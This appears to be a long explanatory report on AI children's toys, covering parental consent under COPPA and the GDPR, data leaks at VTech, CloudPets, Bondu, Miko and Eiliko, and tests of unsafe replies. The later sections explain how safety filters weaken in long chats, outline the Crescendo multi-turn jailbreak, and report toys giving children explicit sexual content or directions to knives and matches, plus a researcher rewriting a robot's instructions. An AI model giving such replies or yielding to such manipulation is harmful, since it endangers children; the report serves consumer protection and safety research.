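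The draft also stated that a company could not make access depend on this second consent. The FTC removed the sentence, explaining that it had held that position since 1999 and that repeating it might confuse people. So a parent who refuses to let a child's data be used for AI training should still be able to use the toy, but the clearest statement of that right is in the FTC's commentary, not in the rule.

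### Can a toy with memory skip consent?

The FTC's 2017 *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule* states that COPPA applies even when a company turns a child's speech into text and deletes the recording at once, because the company collects the recording the moment it receives it. But the FTC promised not to act against such companies, because voice commands help children who cannot yet write and there is little risk that anyone will use such a short-lived recording to contact a child. The 2025 amendments made this a formal exception.

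A narrow exception to parental consent covers audio collected with "no other personal information", used only to answer a specific request and then deleted. A company that relies on it may not disclose the audio to anyone. The company does not have to notify the parent directly, but it must describe the practice in its online notice.

A toy with memory, as usually designed, cannot meet these conditions, because the notes it stores under the family's account are also personal information. The 2017 statement also ruled out using the voice to identify the speaker.

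COPPA covers information that companies collect online, so storing the memories on the toy would not be enough to avoid it. The toy would still have to send them to a remote model for each personalised reply. Only a toy that also ran its language model on board would avoid this, and most cannot.

Even toys without memory may not qualify for the exception. An always-on microphone picks up speech not addressed to the toy, which is hardly a request. FoloToy keeps recordings for up to 24 hours, which is not immediate deletion. "I'm scared when Daddy shouts" is probably not a specific request either, because the FTC had searches and instructions in mind. Taken literally, the words "no other personal information" would exclude every connected device, since each sends an internet address or serial number along with the sound. The FTC cannot have intended that, but it has not made clear to toy makers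 how far the exception extends.

### After a parent agrees

Parents can revoke their consent under COPPA. At any time, a parent can ask what kinds of information the company has collected, see that information, refuse further collection and have it all deleted. The company must check that the person asking is a parent, without making the process unduly burdensome. If a parent refuses further collection, the company may end the service, but it cannot make taking part in an activity conditional on providing more data than the activity reasonably needs.

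FoloToy hides transcripts from parents, which fits poorly with their right to review. The company may hold a child's conversation for only a day, but a parent is entitled to see it during that day.

Parents who do not want to check all this may look for a seal. The FTC approves "safe harbor" programmes, run by industry groups or other bodies, which review their members at least once a year. A company that follows an approved programme's guidelines counts as complying with most of the rule. When senators asked Miko about COPPA, the company cited its certification by one such programme, kidSAFE. Senator Blackburn's office then asked what testing kidSAFE had done of Miko's devices. The question was reasonable, because the rule requires a review of policies, practices and representations but does not mention testing a product's network traffic.

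### Consent in Europe

COPPA almost always requires parental consent, but under the GDPR consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A company can instead rely on a contract with the person, for example, or on its own "legitimate interests" if the person's interests do not outweigh them. The regulation gives children's interests particular weight in that comparison.

Contract is a poor legal ground for processing an AI toy's data, because the parent has the contract with the maker, while most of the data belongs to the child, who has no contract. A maker is therefore likely to rely on legitimate interests or consent to process the conversation itself. If it chooses legitimate interests, it does not have to ask permission first, but it must still inform the family and respect their right to object.

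Under Article 8 of the GDPR, when a service relies on consent, a parent must give it for children below an age that varies by country. Germany kept the default of 16, France chose 15, Italy 14 and Belgium 13, and the UK also uses 13. A company must make reasonable efforts to verify that a parent gave or authorised the consent, taking available technology into account, but the GDPR does not list approved methods as COPPA does. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on consent suggest matching the checks to the risk, so an email may be enough for a low-risk service while a riskier one needs more evidence.

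The GDPR is stricter than COPPA about what makes consent valid. People must be able to refuse without suffering for it, and Article 7 casts doubt on consent that a company requires for a service that does not need the data. If a toy bear will not start until the parent agrees to the use of transcripts for AI training, that consent is almost certainly invalid, because the parent has already paid and the child may already be attached to the bear. The bear does need some data to reply, and a parent who refuses to share it gets a toy that cannot hold a conversation. The Board's guidelines advise companies not to rely on consent where processing is necessary to perform a contract. Consent therefore works best under the GDPR for optional extras that a family can refuse and still have a working toy.

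### One bear and three children

An aunt buys a talking bear for Nora, who is six. Nora's father installs the companion app, creates a profile for her and verifies himself with a payment card. That afternoon Nora's brother Leo, who is 12, and her friend Ben, who is six, both talk to the bear.

An aunt who buys a child an AI teddy bear cannot consent to its data collection, because COPPA recognises only parents and legal guardians. If she set the bear up before wrapping it, though, her own payment card would probably pass the parental consent check. The maker would then have a record of consent that no parent gave, but it might still have met its legal duty to make a reasonable effort to obtain it from a parent.

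COPPA requires consent from "a parent", so Nora's father can consent without her mother agreeing or even knowing. Her mother has the same rights to see the transcripts and have them deleted, but the rule has no procedure for parents who disagree. This could become serious if they separate and the account stays on her father's phone while the bear and its microphone are at her mother's house.

The father could have consented for Leo too, but he created a profile only for Nora. A maker could argue that he knew his son might use the bear, but that argument would be weak if the notice described collecting information from one named child.

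When Ben visits Nora and talks to her bear, nobody has consented for him. Nora's father cannot do so, and Ben's parents may never learn that the bear was listening. The maker can argue that it made reasonable efforts, but any toy company knows that children have friends round. Software could recognise Nora's voice and ignore everyone else's, but it would have to analyse Ben's voice without permission to tell that he wasn't Nora. A simpler option would be a guest button that let the bear answer without storing anything or asking for names, which might bring the visit within COPPA's audio exception. If Nora's father joins in, the GDPR protects his words but COPPA does not.

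Leo turns 13 a few months later. He is no longer a child under COPPA, so the law no longer requires a parent's consent for what the bear collects from him, and it gives him no rights of his own. The ban on indefinite storage should still protect what he said at 12, because it covers information collected from a child. The maker may not know he has turned 13. The FTC expects services aimed mainly at children to treat all their users as children, so it would be sensible for the maker to keep handling his data as it did before.

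In Europe, the change has more effect. Once Leo reaches the age of digital consent in his country, he can withdraw the consent his father gave and demand that his data be deleted. Under the Board's guidelines, the father's consent remains valid until Leo acts, but the company should tell Leo that he can withdraw it. A toy maker would therefore have to contact a teenager about a bear he probably stopped using years earlier.

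### What enforcement has achieved

The FTC brought its first children's privacy case over connected toys against VTech, a maker of electronic learning products, which agreed in 2018 to pay $650,000. By November 2015, about 2.25 million parents had registered accounts for nearly 3 million children on VTech's platform, according to the FTC (2018). About 638,000 of those children had accounts on Kid Connect, an app that worked with some of the toys. The parents had entered their own names and email addresses and their children's names and birth dates, but the FTC alleged that VTech had sent them no direct notice about Kid Connect. Loeb & Loeb's *Toy Maker Agrees to Pay $650,000 to Settle FTC Charges* (2018) also lists failure to verify parental consent among the charges. VTech replied that it had notified parents and that the allegations rested on technical provisions.

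The Kid Connect case matters for AI toys because many of them also rely on a parent opening an account and accepting the terms. That sign-up is not verifiable consent unless something confirms that an adult completed it. The penalty was a modest deterrent, at about a dollar for each child's account.

The FTC alleged that the robot maker Apitor let outside code collect children's locations, and that the code's developer could use the data for any purpose, including advertising. The settlement set a $500,000 penalty but suspended it because Apitor could not pay, according to the Justice Department's *Stipulated Court Order Resolves Allegations that Chinese Toy Maker Apitor Technology Co* (2025). Apitor must pay in full if it lied about its finances. It must also delete the data it collected unlawfully unless it now notifies parents and gets their consent, and check that any outside software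 it uses complies with COPPA.

In 2018, Irwin Reyes and colleagues ran automated tests on 5,855 popular free children's apps and found that a majority potentially violated COPPA, mainly because of third-party code (*"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"*).

As of 31 May 2026, the FTC listed no newer toy case among its children's privacy actions. Entertainment companies faced larger penalties. Disney's was $10 million, over children's data collected through YouTube videos, and the games company Cognosphere's was $20 million, in a case that also involved deceptive in-game sales. In March 2026, Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand urged the FTC to pursue AI toy makers. In their letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), they cited PIRG's findings that some toys failed to collect consent, and noted that an Amazon search for "AI toys" returned more than 2,000 results. At the rate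 of enforcement so far, a small seller has little reason to expect FTC action.

States may do more to enforce COPPA. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reported that a federal court in Michigan dismissed the state's other privacy claims against the streaming company Roku but let its COPPA claims proceed. State attorneys general can therefore use COPPA in federal court even when claims under their own laws fail.

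### Do parents know what they are agreeing to?

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested whether people read notices by asking 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick sign-up. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour. Nearly all the students missed a clause in the terms of service that took their first-born child as payment. Parents buying a toy may be more careful than students joining a website, but they are probably also in more of a hurry.

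Parents who understand a rule may still decide to get round it. *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age*, by danah boyd, Eszter Hargittai and colleagues, reports a 2011 survey of 1,007 US parents of children aged 10 to 14. Just over half of those with a 12-year-old said the child was on Facebook, which had a minimum age of 13, and about three quarters of that group had helped to create the account. Facebook had avoided COPPA's consent rules by excluding younger children, so parents who saw no harm in the service had no honest way to give permission. A toy labelled 13+ could lead parents to do the same, buying it for an eight-year-old and entering a false birthday.

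COPPA does not require notice to children, so a parent's consent does not change what the child understands about the toy. Emily McReynolds and colleagues watched families play with Hello Barbie and another talking toy for *Toys that Listen*, a small 2017 study, and found that children often did not realise other people might hear what they told the toys.

### Family choice or a burden on parents?

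One argument for parental consent is that families want different things. A parent whose child has a speech delay may want months of transcripts to show a therapist, while another may not want a single sentence stored. A single rule for both would be wrong for at least one of them. Consent also makes enforcement easier. The FTC could act against VTech and Apitor without proving that any child was harmed, because it only had to show that the companies had not notified parents or obtained their agreement.

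Critics reply that consent shifts the job of protecting children from the company, which knows what its servers do, to a parent who does not. Few parents could check every company behind a toy or tell whether each keeps its promises. Refusing is hard once the child has seen the toy. A parent who agrees also appears to share the blame for whatever follows.

Some of COPPA's limits apply even when a parent has consented. A company may not require a child to disclose more personal information than is reasonably necessary to participate, which the FTC describes as an outright prohibition. Together with the limit on storage, this should mean that a company cannot collect unlimited data by persuading a parent to agree. A coalition of state attorneys general similarly told the FTC that telling parents about a practice should not determine whether it was necessary.

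The prohibition is weak because it depends on the word "necessary". The FTC considered defining the activities the prohibition applies to but decided against it, and it did not specify which uses of data are never necessary. A company that advertises a bear as a friend who remembers everything can argue that the bear needs to remember everything. Until the FTC or a court tests that argument, protection depends mostly on the parent's decision at set-up, which is what critics object to.

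Some companies and advocates want app stores or device makers to verify each parent once, so that families don't have to prove their identity to every company. The FTC took comments on the idea but did not add it to the rule. Several states are moving toward it on their own. Inside Privacy (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Supreme Court let Texas's app store law stay in force during an appeal, and that a similar Alabama law takes effect in January 2027. These laws cover minors who download apps, but a toy's companion app normally goes on the parent's phone. Even a version written for toys would establish only that Nora's father is an adult with a daughter. The app store would have no more information about Ben than the toy's maker does.

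## Leaks of children's conversations and the security rules

When Nora's father lets a toy maker store her conversations, he also trusts the company to keep strangers from accessing them, and he has no way to check that it does. Most of what the public knows about the security of children's toys comes from outsiders who breached it.

### From VTech to Eiliko

In November 2015 an intruder copied customer data from the toy maker VTech through a website flaw that let outsiders send commands to the database behind it. VTech counted about 4.9 million parents' accounts and 6.4 million children's profiles worldwide. The FTC's lower figure of nearly 3 million children matches VTech's count for the United States. The intruder also took photos and chat logs. VTech learned of the theft from a journalist, and a month after the theft it added a clause to its terms in which customers acknowledged that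 their information might not be secure. The FTC alleged that VTech had broken a promise to encrypt customers' data. Besides the $650,000 penalty, the settlement required a security programme with outside audits for 20 years.

The My Friend Cayla doll answered questions through a phone app, and its Bluetooth link required no code, so a stranger within about ten metres could connect a phone and listen or speak through the doll. In February 2017 Germany's Federal Network Agency banned it under a telecommunications law against listening devices disguised as everyday objects. Because possession was also an offence, the agency told parents to destroy the doll, though it did not prosecute them. Nobody published a count of affected children, and no case of a stranger using the doll on a child became known. The agency acted on the risk rather than a known incident, which is unusual in this field.

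The CloudPets leak followed days later. These soft toys carried voice messages between children and parents. Fortune (2017) reported that their maker, Spiral Toys of California, relied on a Romanian company for the app. The customer database was on the open internet without a password. Someone sent the security researcher Troy Hunt about 583,000 of the account records. *Data from connected CloudPets teddy bears leaked and ransomed* describes how Hunt checked them with a man in a class he was teaching, whose record was time-stamped Christmas Day, when his daughter got the toy. Hunt put the total at more than 820,000 accounts, with links to about 2.2 million voice recordings. Intruders had already deleted the data and demanded a ransom. Spiral Toys denied that anyone had stolen recordings, and no regulator announced a fine.

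In January 2026 a neighbour who had pre-ordered Bondu toys asked the security researcher Joseph Thacker whether they were safe. *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026) recounts that a colleague, Joel Margolis, found the company's staff console on the public web within about half an hour. Anyone with a Google account could log in. The console contained transcripts of all the children's conversations with the toy, along with names, birth dates, relatives' names and the goals parents had set for each child. A separate flaw let anyone who guessed the ID number of a child's profile see that profile.

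Margolis emailed Bondu's support address on a Saturday afternoon and then tried to reach the chief executive on LinkedIn. The console went offline ten minutes after the full report arrived, a little over two hours after the first email. Axios' *Senator presses AI toy company on child data privacy* (2026) reports that the console returned the next day with proper login checks. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that Bondu said it had found no evidence of access by anyone but the researchers. Thacker says Bondu's access logs supported this.

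The number of children affected is unknown. Hassan (2026), a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, wrote to Bondu citing more than 50,000 transcripts of conversations and asked how many children they came from and whether Bondu had told its customers. Hassan also quoted the company's claim that only "authorized core team members" could see personal data. According to Thacker, the whole team shared customer support work, so every employee had access before any outsider did.

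The Miko case followed two weeks after the Bondu story broke. Staff for Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal examined the network traffic of a Miko 3 robot. Blackburn's office told the company they had found that anyone could download what appeared to be all the robot's spoken replies since December 2025, from thousands and possibly tens of thousands of conversations. 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (2026) reports that NBC News viewed the files and could follow conversations from the robot's side alone. Many replies contained a child's name. Miko took the files down the same day, and its chief executive, Sneh Vaswani, denied any "breach or leak of user data" on the grounds that the files held no children's voices.

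That denial is accurate about voices but otherwise hard to accept, because a reply that comforts a named child about a shouting father reveals most of what the child said. In a press release five days later, Miko (2026) claimed to store no personal data, while advertising a robot that learns the child's name. The release also cites yearly outside security audits, which evidently did not find the open files before Senate staff did.

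The largest exposure of conversations came in October 2026. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Verge, in which the researcher Sammy Azdoufal accessed 13 million conversations and more than 31,000 children's profiles. Adults use the Eiliko desk robot too, so most of the conversations may not be children's. Azdoufal could search them by keyword. When a reporter talked with a new robot, which said "Your secrets are safe with me," Azdoufal obtained the full transcript within minutes.

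Azdoufal could also change what the robot said by altering its memory and instructions. After he did so, it told the reporter that her parents had died in a car crash, and in a later test it issued sexually explicit commands. He said an attacker could have done this to every Eiliko at once. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure.

### What went wrong each time

None of these failures took much skill to exploit. One database had no password, one staff console accepted any visitor with a Google account, and one store of audio files had no access controls. In every case except Cayla, the damage was large because the company kept every family's data in one place, so a single mistake exposed all of it.

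Most of the people who found these leaks meant well, but they may not be typical of everyone who gained access. Many people had accessed CloudPets' data without permission before Hunt heard of the leak. A company's statement that it found no other access is only as reliable as its logs, which is presumably why Hassan asked Bondu for the basis of its claim.

Toys also outlast the companies that support them. In 2018 researchers working for Mozilla found that CloudPets still had Bluetooth flaws and that its app pointed to a web address anyone could buy. Amazon, Walmart and Target then stopped selling the toys, but those already in homes were not fixed. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing. Its $800 conversational robot for children, Moxie, needed the company's servers to talk, so families faced losing that ability. Embodied later released software that let owners with technical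 skills run their own server.

### The security rules now in force

Schneier (2017), in *IoT Teddy Bear Leaked Personal Audio Recordings*, endorsed the view that makers of connected devices would one day make them secure by default, and that parents should buy an ordinary bear until then. Lawmakers have since written several sets of security requirements.

| Rule | Start date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
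| GDPR | May 2018 | Secure personal data in proportion to the risk; report breaches |
| UK product security regime | 29 April 2024 | No shared default passwords; publish a contact for security reports; state how long updates will last |
| EU radio equipment rules | 1 August 2025 | Build safeguards for personal data and privacy into the toy |
| COPPA's written security programme | 22 April 2026 | Name a responsible employee; assess risks yearly; test and monitor safeguards |
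| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting from 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 | Report exploited flaws; control access; supply security updates |

The EU's radio rules apply to any wireless toy that can handle personal data, even one that never goes online, so they would cover a doll like Cayla. They govern the equipment but not the maker's servers. The Cyber Resilience Act also counts remote processing as part of the product if the maker is responsible for the software and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. An AI toy's conversation service fits that description.

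The Act also normally requires makers to provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. A company that is closing must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers before it stops operating. This would give families notice, but a bankrupt company could not fix security flaws in its toys.

COPPA already required "reasonable procedures" to protect children's information. The 2025 amendments require a written security programme, scaled to the company's size and the sensitivity of the data. Before passing children's information to another company, a toy maker must also get written assurances that the recipient can protect it.

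Breach-notice rules vary by jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company must tell its regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Every US state has a breach-notice law, but most define the protected information as a name combined with something like a Social Security number, a bank account or a driving licence number. A child's name, birthday and conversations with a toy would not normally qualify. North Dakota is an exception because its list includes a date of birth. COPPA does not require companies to tell parents about a breach.

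### Would these rules have stopped the Bondu exposure?

The British rules would have done little to help, because the toy's password was not the problem. Their requirement for a security contact might have saved Margolis from searching for the chief executive on LinkedIn. The EU's radio rules would also have missed the main flaw, because it was in a web console.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer. Its access-control duty would clearly cover the service that released profiles to anyone with the right number. It is less clear whether the duty would cover the staff console. A toy can talk without one, but this console could also update the toys' software, which ties it to the product. These duties do not apply until December 2027. The reporting duty already in force would probably not have covered the discovery, because it concerns flaws that someone has exploited maliciously, and the Act's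 preamble exempts good-faith research. The same exemption may apply to Energize Lab if it sells Eiliko in Europe, unless the exposure counts as a "severe incident", which companies must also report.

COPPA's requirement for a written security programme might have been the most useful rule, had it applied three months earlier. A company that tested its safeguards would have had a fair chance of finding the open console, which an outsider found in half an hour. But the rule does not require an independent test, and a small company can write a respectable programme without testing its own login page. The older duty to maintain reasonable procedures did apply in January 2026, and a console open to anyone with a Google account looks like a breach of it. The FTC could also treat Bondu's advertised "industry-standard safeguards" as a deceptive claim, as it did with VTech's promise of encryption.

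The exposure was probably already unlawful in the United States, and the new rules mainly make such a case easier to prove. They would prevent a similar leak only if the toy's maker expects someone to check whether it follows them.

### Storing less, or nothing

A toy maker can reduce the harm of a break-in by storing fewer conversations. Thacker praised Bondu for automatically deleting audio recordings after a set period, but the company kept the transcripts.

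If Bondu had deleted transcripts within a day, as FoloToy says it does with its own, the researchers would have found only one day's conversations, though they would still have found names, birthdays and family members. Quick deletion would also remove features that parents pay for, since Bondu's app lets them review a child's chats and the toy uses earlier conversations to keep its replies consistent. It can destroy evidence too. Hassan asked Bondu why it keeps transcripts and whether it checks them for signs of a crime before a parent deletes them. If the girl in the bedtime example has a violent father, he may be able to delete the transcripts.

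As a compromise, the maker could encrypt transcripts with a key kept only on the parent's phone, so that an intruder in the staff console would see scrambled text. The language model would still need readable text while it composed a reply, the phone would have to supply any memories the toy used, and a parent who lost the key could no longer read the transcripts.

Running the language model inside the toy removes the need to send conversations anywhere, but the hardware is a serious obstacle. A small model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) takes up about 1.5 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, while the cheap chips in many Wi-Fi gadgets have a few megabytes of memory. The chip must also read nearly the whole model for each fragment of text it generates. Speech at an ordinary pace takes three or four fragments a second, so the chip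 must move at least 5 gigabytes of data every second. A recent smartphone can manage that, but in a plush toy the necessary chip adds cost and heat and drains the battery. A parent's phone could run the model instead, but the maker would have to secure the Bluetooth link between the phone and the toy better than Cayla's.

Small models also tend to follow instructions less reliably than large ones, so a child's conversations might be more private but the toy's answers worse. The maker would not see those answers unless a parent complained. Someone who stole the toy or bought it second-hand might recover its stored memories of one child, a much smaller loss than 50,000 transcripts.

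Local processing would not end the security problem either, because the maker must still send software fixes to the toy. Bondu's console could install new software on the toys, and an attacker with that power could add a version that records conversations, even if none were already stored.

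## Unsuitable answers and why filters fail

A toy that keeps every conversation secure can still give a child an unsuitable answer. The language models behind most AI toys were trained on text written largely by and for adults, so they can produce text about drugs as easily as text about children's topics. A toy maker that rents a model cannot remove that ability, so it can only try to block unsuitable answers before the toy speaks them.

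### How makers adapt a model for children

The maker first decides which model to rent. Suppliers train their models to refuse some requests, but mostly with adults in mind, and an adult who asks a frank question about sex should usually get a frank answer. Models also differ in what they refuse. FoloToy let owners of its Kumma bear choose between several models on a web page. Murray and colleagues found that the bear told them where to find matches when it ran on its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. When it ran on a model from the French company Mistral and they asked how to light a match, it gave detailed steps, then warned them not to play with matches alone. A parent who switched models could not have known how the safeguards would change.

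The maker then writes the system prompt, the hidden instructions that tell the model to act as a children's toy. The model treats these instructions as part of the text it is continuing, and no separate program enforces them. They also leave many cases undecided. An instruction to avoid violence, for example, would not settle whether the toy can talk about death in battle or a warrior's weapons. With the user's age set to 5, Curio's Grok rocket chatted about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology, but changed the subject when a tester asked whether a Norse warrior would have weapons.

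A maker can also block particular words or subjects. Word lists are inexpensive and predictable, but they miss anything a child phrases differently, and a list that contains "shoot" will interrupt a conversation about basketball. Filters that score the meaning of a message do better, but the maker has to choose how high a score triggers the stock reply. A lower threshold stops more bad answers but also more harmless ones.

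A stock reply can be a bad answer too. Miko 3 often told PIRG's testers that a grown-up could explain a subject better, which is a sensible reply to a question about cocaine. But a strict filter might give the same reply to a girl who says "I'm scared when Daddy shouts", and the nearest grown-up may be the one she is afraid of. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that when testers mentioned being hurt or scared, some toys suggested talking to a trusted adult, some carried on as if it were a game, and others refused to discuss it.

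Outsiders rarely know which of these methods a toy uses. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blackburn asked toy makers to list their safeguards against sexual and violent content by 6 January 2026. The next day, Fairplay published a letter in which more than 100 organisations and individuals urged the companies to make their answers public.

### Why protection weakens in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. That month, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT.

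Safeguards weaken in long conversations partly because a model bases each reply on all the text it has received. At the start of a chat, most of that text is the maker's instructions. After half an hour, a few hundred words of instructions may sit beside several thousand words of conversation, which then has more influence on the next reply. That conversation includes the model's own replies, so once a toy bear has answered one question that was slightly too adult, it is more likely to answer another.

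Gradual changes of subject also get past filters. A filter that scores one message at a time may accept each one, even though the tenth is far from the first. In 2024 Microsoft researchers described a deliberate version of this called Crescendo. The user opens with a harmless question, then keeps referring back to the model's own answers to lead it further from that starting point. A child who keeps asking "why?" and "what else?" could do much the same by accident.

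A maker can have the filter read the whole conversation, which costs money and adds delay, or it can limit the toy's memory. In PIRG's 2025 tests, Miko 3 treated nearly every prompt as a new conversation. When a researcher told it his favourite colour and immediately asked what it was, the robot could not tell him. This made it a dull companion, but there was no long conversation in which its guardrails could weaken.

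### PIRG's 2025 tests

PIRG's researchers bought four toys in 2025 and fully tested three, because the fourth, Robot MINI, could not hold an internet connection. They asked the toys about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and about sex, drugs and violence, first in brief exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to 5 on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting.

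| Test | Grok (Curio) | Miko 3 | Kumma (FoloToy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous household items | Gave a location for plastic bags, refused most other questions | Gave locations for matches and plastic bags | Gave locations for pills, knives, plastic bags and matches |
| Adult subjects, short chats | Usually changed the subject | Usually referred the child to a grown-up | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
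| Adult subjects, long chats | Kept its limits | Did not sustain a long chat | Discussed sex in explicit detail |

In one conversation with Kumma, the testers talked about a children's cartoon and innocent things to do on a date, then used a single word for unconventional sex. The bear explained the subject at length and asked what the user would enjoy. In longer sessions with more persistent questions, it brought up sexual scenarios that no tester had mentioned, including some involving teachers and students or parents and children. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, but they were more troubled that the bear kept adding new material.

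Some problems did not involve adult subjects. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as the title of a shooting game meant for players aged 17 and over, and began describing the game to a user registered as five years old. All three toys also answered questions about whether God is real or the Bible is true. Their answers were mild, but some parents would want to have that conversation themselves.

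FoloToy temporarily suspended sales of its AI toys after PIRG published the results, and OpenAI cut off the company's access the same month. Combs (2025) reports in *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns* that FoloToy changed the bear after an internal safety audit.

### More than a quarter of replies

Common Sense Media tested three toys for its January 2026 assessment: Curio's Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. Its researchers used accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. They asked the toys set questions and played with them freely, then rated the replies against the organisation's own standard for age-appropriate content. They judged 27% of the replies unsuitable for children, in categories that included self-harm, drugs, risky advice, unsafe role-play and inappropriate personal boundaries.

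The toys' replies were wrong in different ways. Bondu explained a slang term for cannabis to a user with a stated age of 6, accurately and in a friendly tone. Miko 3 gave a supposed eight-year-old who liked jumping off a bunk bed a list of other places to jump from, some of which could kill a child, with only a reminder to be safe. Bondu responded well when a tester posing as an eight-year-old made a series of statements about self-harm, but in the next exchange it gave information about hazardous household chemicals and asked follow-up questions. The filter recognised the subject when the tester stated it openly and missed it one step later. Bondu also gave a confident wrong answer to a question about the elements, which safety filters aren't designed to catch.

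The 27% figure comes from tests that included deliberately difficult questions, so it can't be taken as the share of unsuitable answers an ordinary child hears. A child who mostly asks for jokes and animal noises will hear far fewer. In a Common Sense Media poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys said the toy had said something inappropriate. The organisation treats its own 27% figure as evidence that the real rate is much higher, but the two can't be compared directly because 27% is a share of test replies and 4% is a share of families. The poll probably does understate the problem, since a third of those parents were unsure whether it had happened.

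Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, considers these toys' safeguards insufficient but better than those of chatbots designed for adults, such as Character.ai.

### The 2026 tests

PIRG tested seven toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2026*, published on 17 November, and bought six of them on Amazon. Daily Voice reports that two of the seven, the GoLabs AI Panda (a $120 stuffed toy) and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny (sold for children as young as three), gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects. The panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The rabbit gave locations for bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags. In both toys, the filters became less reliable as the conversation went on.

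Kumma, the worst performer of 2025, now ended inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Miko told Giella that PIRG had also said its robot had the most consistent guardrails. The company added that its robot beats leading general-purpose models on the company's own child-safety tests, but this is a weak comparison because suppliers design those models for adults.

NBC News tested three more of Amazon's top-ranking AI toys that month. TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026) reports that the Contixo Pixie-Paw described historical atrocities in graphic detail when asked. Another toy kept switching from English to Mandarin without warning, and a rabbit sold as an educational tool misspelled "apple". Carley's *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (2026) also describes the Ebloma ILY, a toy yeti that directed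 children to batteries and plastic bags.

Kumma's improvement is good evidence that its earlier behaviour was avoidable, since a small company fixed the fault, or at least the version testers had publicised, within a year. But FoloToy had unusually strong reasons to act, because it had lost its model supplier and stopped its own sales. It is also unclear what FoloToy changed. It may have moved to another model, added a filter or rewritten the toy's instructions, and only some of those would help with a subject that nobody has tested yet.

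Alilo also had a warning in December 2025, when PIRG reported explicit answers from its rabbit. The company said it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review", but a year later the rabbit failed in the same way. Alilo could have changed the replies at any time without a recall. Bad publicity was apparently not enough to solve the problem, and no public body had told the company to fix the rabbit and prove that the fix worked before selling more.

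### How much the tests prove

All the testers were adults, and they were trying to make the toys fail. A four-year-old has a smaller vocabulary, wanders off the subject and mispronounces words, so speech recognition may turn an innocent question into something else. Adult testers could miss such errors. But children are persistent, and a ten-year-old who discovers that a younger sibling's bear will talk about sex may probe it as hard as any researcher.

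Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the tests cover only a sample of a toy's replies, so the tests are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If a toy gives 300 suitable replies in a row, a tester can be fairly confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%. At that rate, a child who hears 100 replies a day could still get a bad one daily. Real failures probably cluster in long chats and on certain subjects, so a short test can make a poor toy look reliable.

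The three sets of researchers also tested only a few of the thousands of toys on sale, and did not choose them at random. Their results date quickly, because a maker or supplier can replace a toy's AI model overnight. Miko 3 mostly deflected difficult questions in November 2025, suggested dangerous places to jump from in an assessment published two months later, and did well in November 2026. The toy may have changed between tests, or the testers may have asked different things.

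### Models for teenagers in toys for three-year-olds

OpenAI told PIRG that children under 13 may not use any of its models. Perplexity, which Curio lists among the companies that may handle children's data, also excludes under-13s. Yet toys that run on these companies' models are sold for children as young as three. In November 2026, campaigners found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Many listings promoted the toys for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18, and one plush rabbit for ages three and up could connect to ChatGPT. An earlier NBC News investigation, reposted as *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* (2026), found more than two dozen toys advertised as running on leading companies' models. Some of those claims may be false, since sellers have an obvious reason to use a famous name.

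The suppliers have a reasonable explanation. An age limit of 13 matches the age at which COPPA stops applying, so it reflects privacy law as much as any finding about what a younger child can safely hear. The limit also applies to people who use a chatbot directly, whereas a toy maker is a business customer that can add its own instructions and filters. OpenAI pointed PIRG to policies requiring such customers to "keep minors safe" and prevent exposure to sexual or violent content. It also said it offers tools for detecting harmful material and monitors its services for violations.

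Suppliers apply those policies weakly. PIRG could not establish whether toy makers had to use OpenAI's detection tools. In 2026 its researchers, acting as developers, built simulated teddy bears on the platforms of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's sign-up question about products for minors did not stop them. R.J. Cross of PIRG told NBC News that AI companies say their models are not for children but are "very hands-off about the question of safety" when other companies put them in toys.

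### Who could be liable for a harmful reply

If a toy bear tells a six-year-old how to light a match and she burns herself, her family could sue several companies under existing law, though no court has yet decided a case like this.

The toy maker is the obvious defendant. In many US states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm, so a family could point to rival toys that refused the same question. Kumma's later improvement would be less useful against FoloToy, because US courts generally do not accept a later fix as proof that the original was defective. They may allow it as evidence that a safer design was feasible, if the company denies that.

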